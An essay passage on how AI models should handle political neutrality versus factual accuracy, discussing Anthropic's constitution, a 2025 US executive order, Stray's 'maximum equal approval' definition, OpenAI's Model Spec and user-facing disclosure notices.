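Anthropic emphasises character and judgement more than rules, a contrast that Mowshowitz thinks has widened. In the constitution it published in January 2026, the company asks its Claude models to state clear evidence plainly, even when it is unwelcome. Claude should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and should not usually volunteer opinions on heated political issues. Anthropic adds that none of this justifies false balance.

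Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness covers a narrower problem. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as two essays defending rival health policies, and another model judges whether the two replies are equally thorough and willing. This is a sensible test for questions of value, but it compares the replies with each other and not with the evidence, so two equally misleading essays could pass.

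President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets rules for the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful on factual questions, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. On values, the order calls for neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas", and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, a memo from the White House budget office turned these principles into contract terms, which mostly cover documentation and a way for users to report biased answers.

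An order that demands neutrality but singles out one side's programme as dogma is open to the objection that it isn't neutral itself. It is also hard to apply to factual questions, because the buyer may have its own view of which information is reliable. Suppose an agency official asks whether vaccines cause autism. A model that follows the research will answer no. If the official regards the CDC's current page as reliable, the model has failed to acknowledge contradictory information, and the vendor could face a complaint even though the answer is scientifically correct.

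The two companies and the government all say that models should be accurate about facts and restrained about values. The BBC applies a similar rule through "due" impartiality, and Wikipedia through due weight, although both rely on human editors to apply it. Anyone who adopts such a rule still has to decide which questions are about facts and which are about values.

### Who classifies the question?

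In practice, the company behind the system decides which standard applies, through its written policies, its training of the model, or a decision to let the model work it out each time. The company may have an interest in the answer. When Triedman and Shmatikov asked models whether AI benefits society, without supplying any arguments, every model chose yes every time. The question involves unsettled facts and disputed values, and the firms that trained these models earn money from AI. Forcing the models to choose may explain part of this unanimity. Even so, an outside reviewer should probably classify questions about AI companies and their products.

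Disputes over whether a question is settled need their own rule, based on who disagrees and about what. If many specialists doubt that a question is settled, it is open, but if the doubt comes almost entirely from outside the field, the system can report a political dispute about a settled finding. This is better than treating a question as open whenever somebody says it is, which would let anyone persistent enough reopen any question, as the tobacco industry did for decades. It is also better than deferring to a single authority, because the system's classifications would then change whenever that authority changed its position.

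Splitting the claim further often helps. A system can agree with the CDC's revised page that direct research on some infant vaccines is thin, and still treat it as settled that vaccines do not cause autism. People also make the opposite mistake and present a question of value as though it were a settled scientific question. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school closure prevents, but their expertise doesn't determine how many lost days of teaching one prevented infection is worth.

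One alternative is to let the people who disagree judge the answer. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls this maximum equal approval. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides.

Suppose an answer about school vaccine rules satisfies 85% of supporters and 45% of opponents, and a reworded version satisfies 70% of each. Stray's definition favours the reworded version, which seems right for a question of value. Now suppose a plain "no" to whether vaccines cause autism satisfies 95% of people who reject the link and 5% of those who believe in it, while a vague paragraph about both sides satisfies 50% of each. The definition would favour the vague paragraph, so someone would have to identify questions of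 settled fact and exclude them before applying it.

Companies can also consult the public about the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's goal as AI that more people can access, understand and help shape. In an earlier project, OpenAI had people rank four possible answers to each prompt, then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, to see where public preferences differed from company principles. OpenAI acknowledged that the Spec leaves much unspecified and that the ranking depends on which model interprets it. Even when a rule is published, then, much still depends on the person or model applying it.

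Users can't examine every classification, but they should be able to find out how the system classified their question, which standard it applied, who set that rule and when someone last reviewed it. The urn experiment by López-Pérez and colleagues suggests that an exact description is better than a general warning. For the school question, a notice might read: "We treat the safety of the measles vaccine as settled, based on systematic reviews we last checked in November 2026. We treat school requirements as partly a matter of values and give each main position one document. Our editorial team set these rules, and you can challenge them here."

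The notice is especially important when a business builds a product on another company's model. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI allowed such a business to have the model argue against affirmative action, and acknowledged that the user might not know. A person who asked that product for its opinion would get one side of a question about values, with no sign that anyone had chosen that side.
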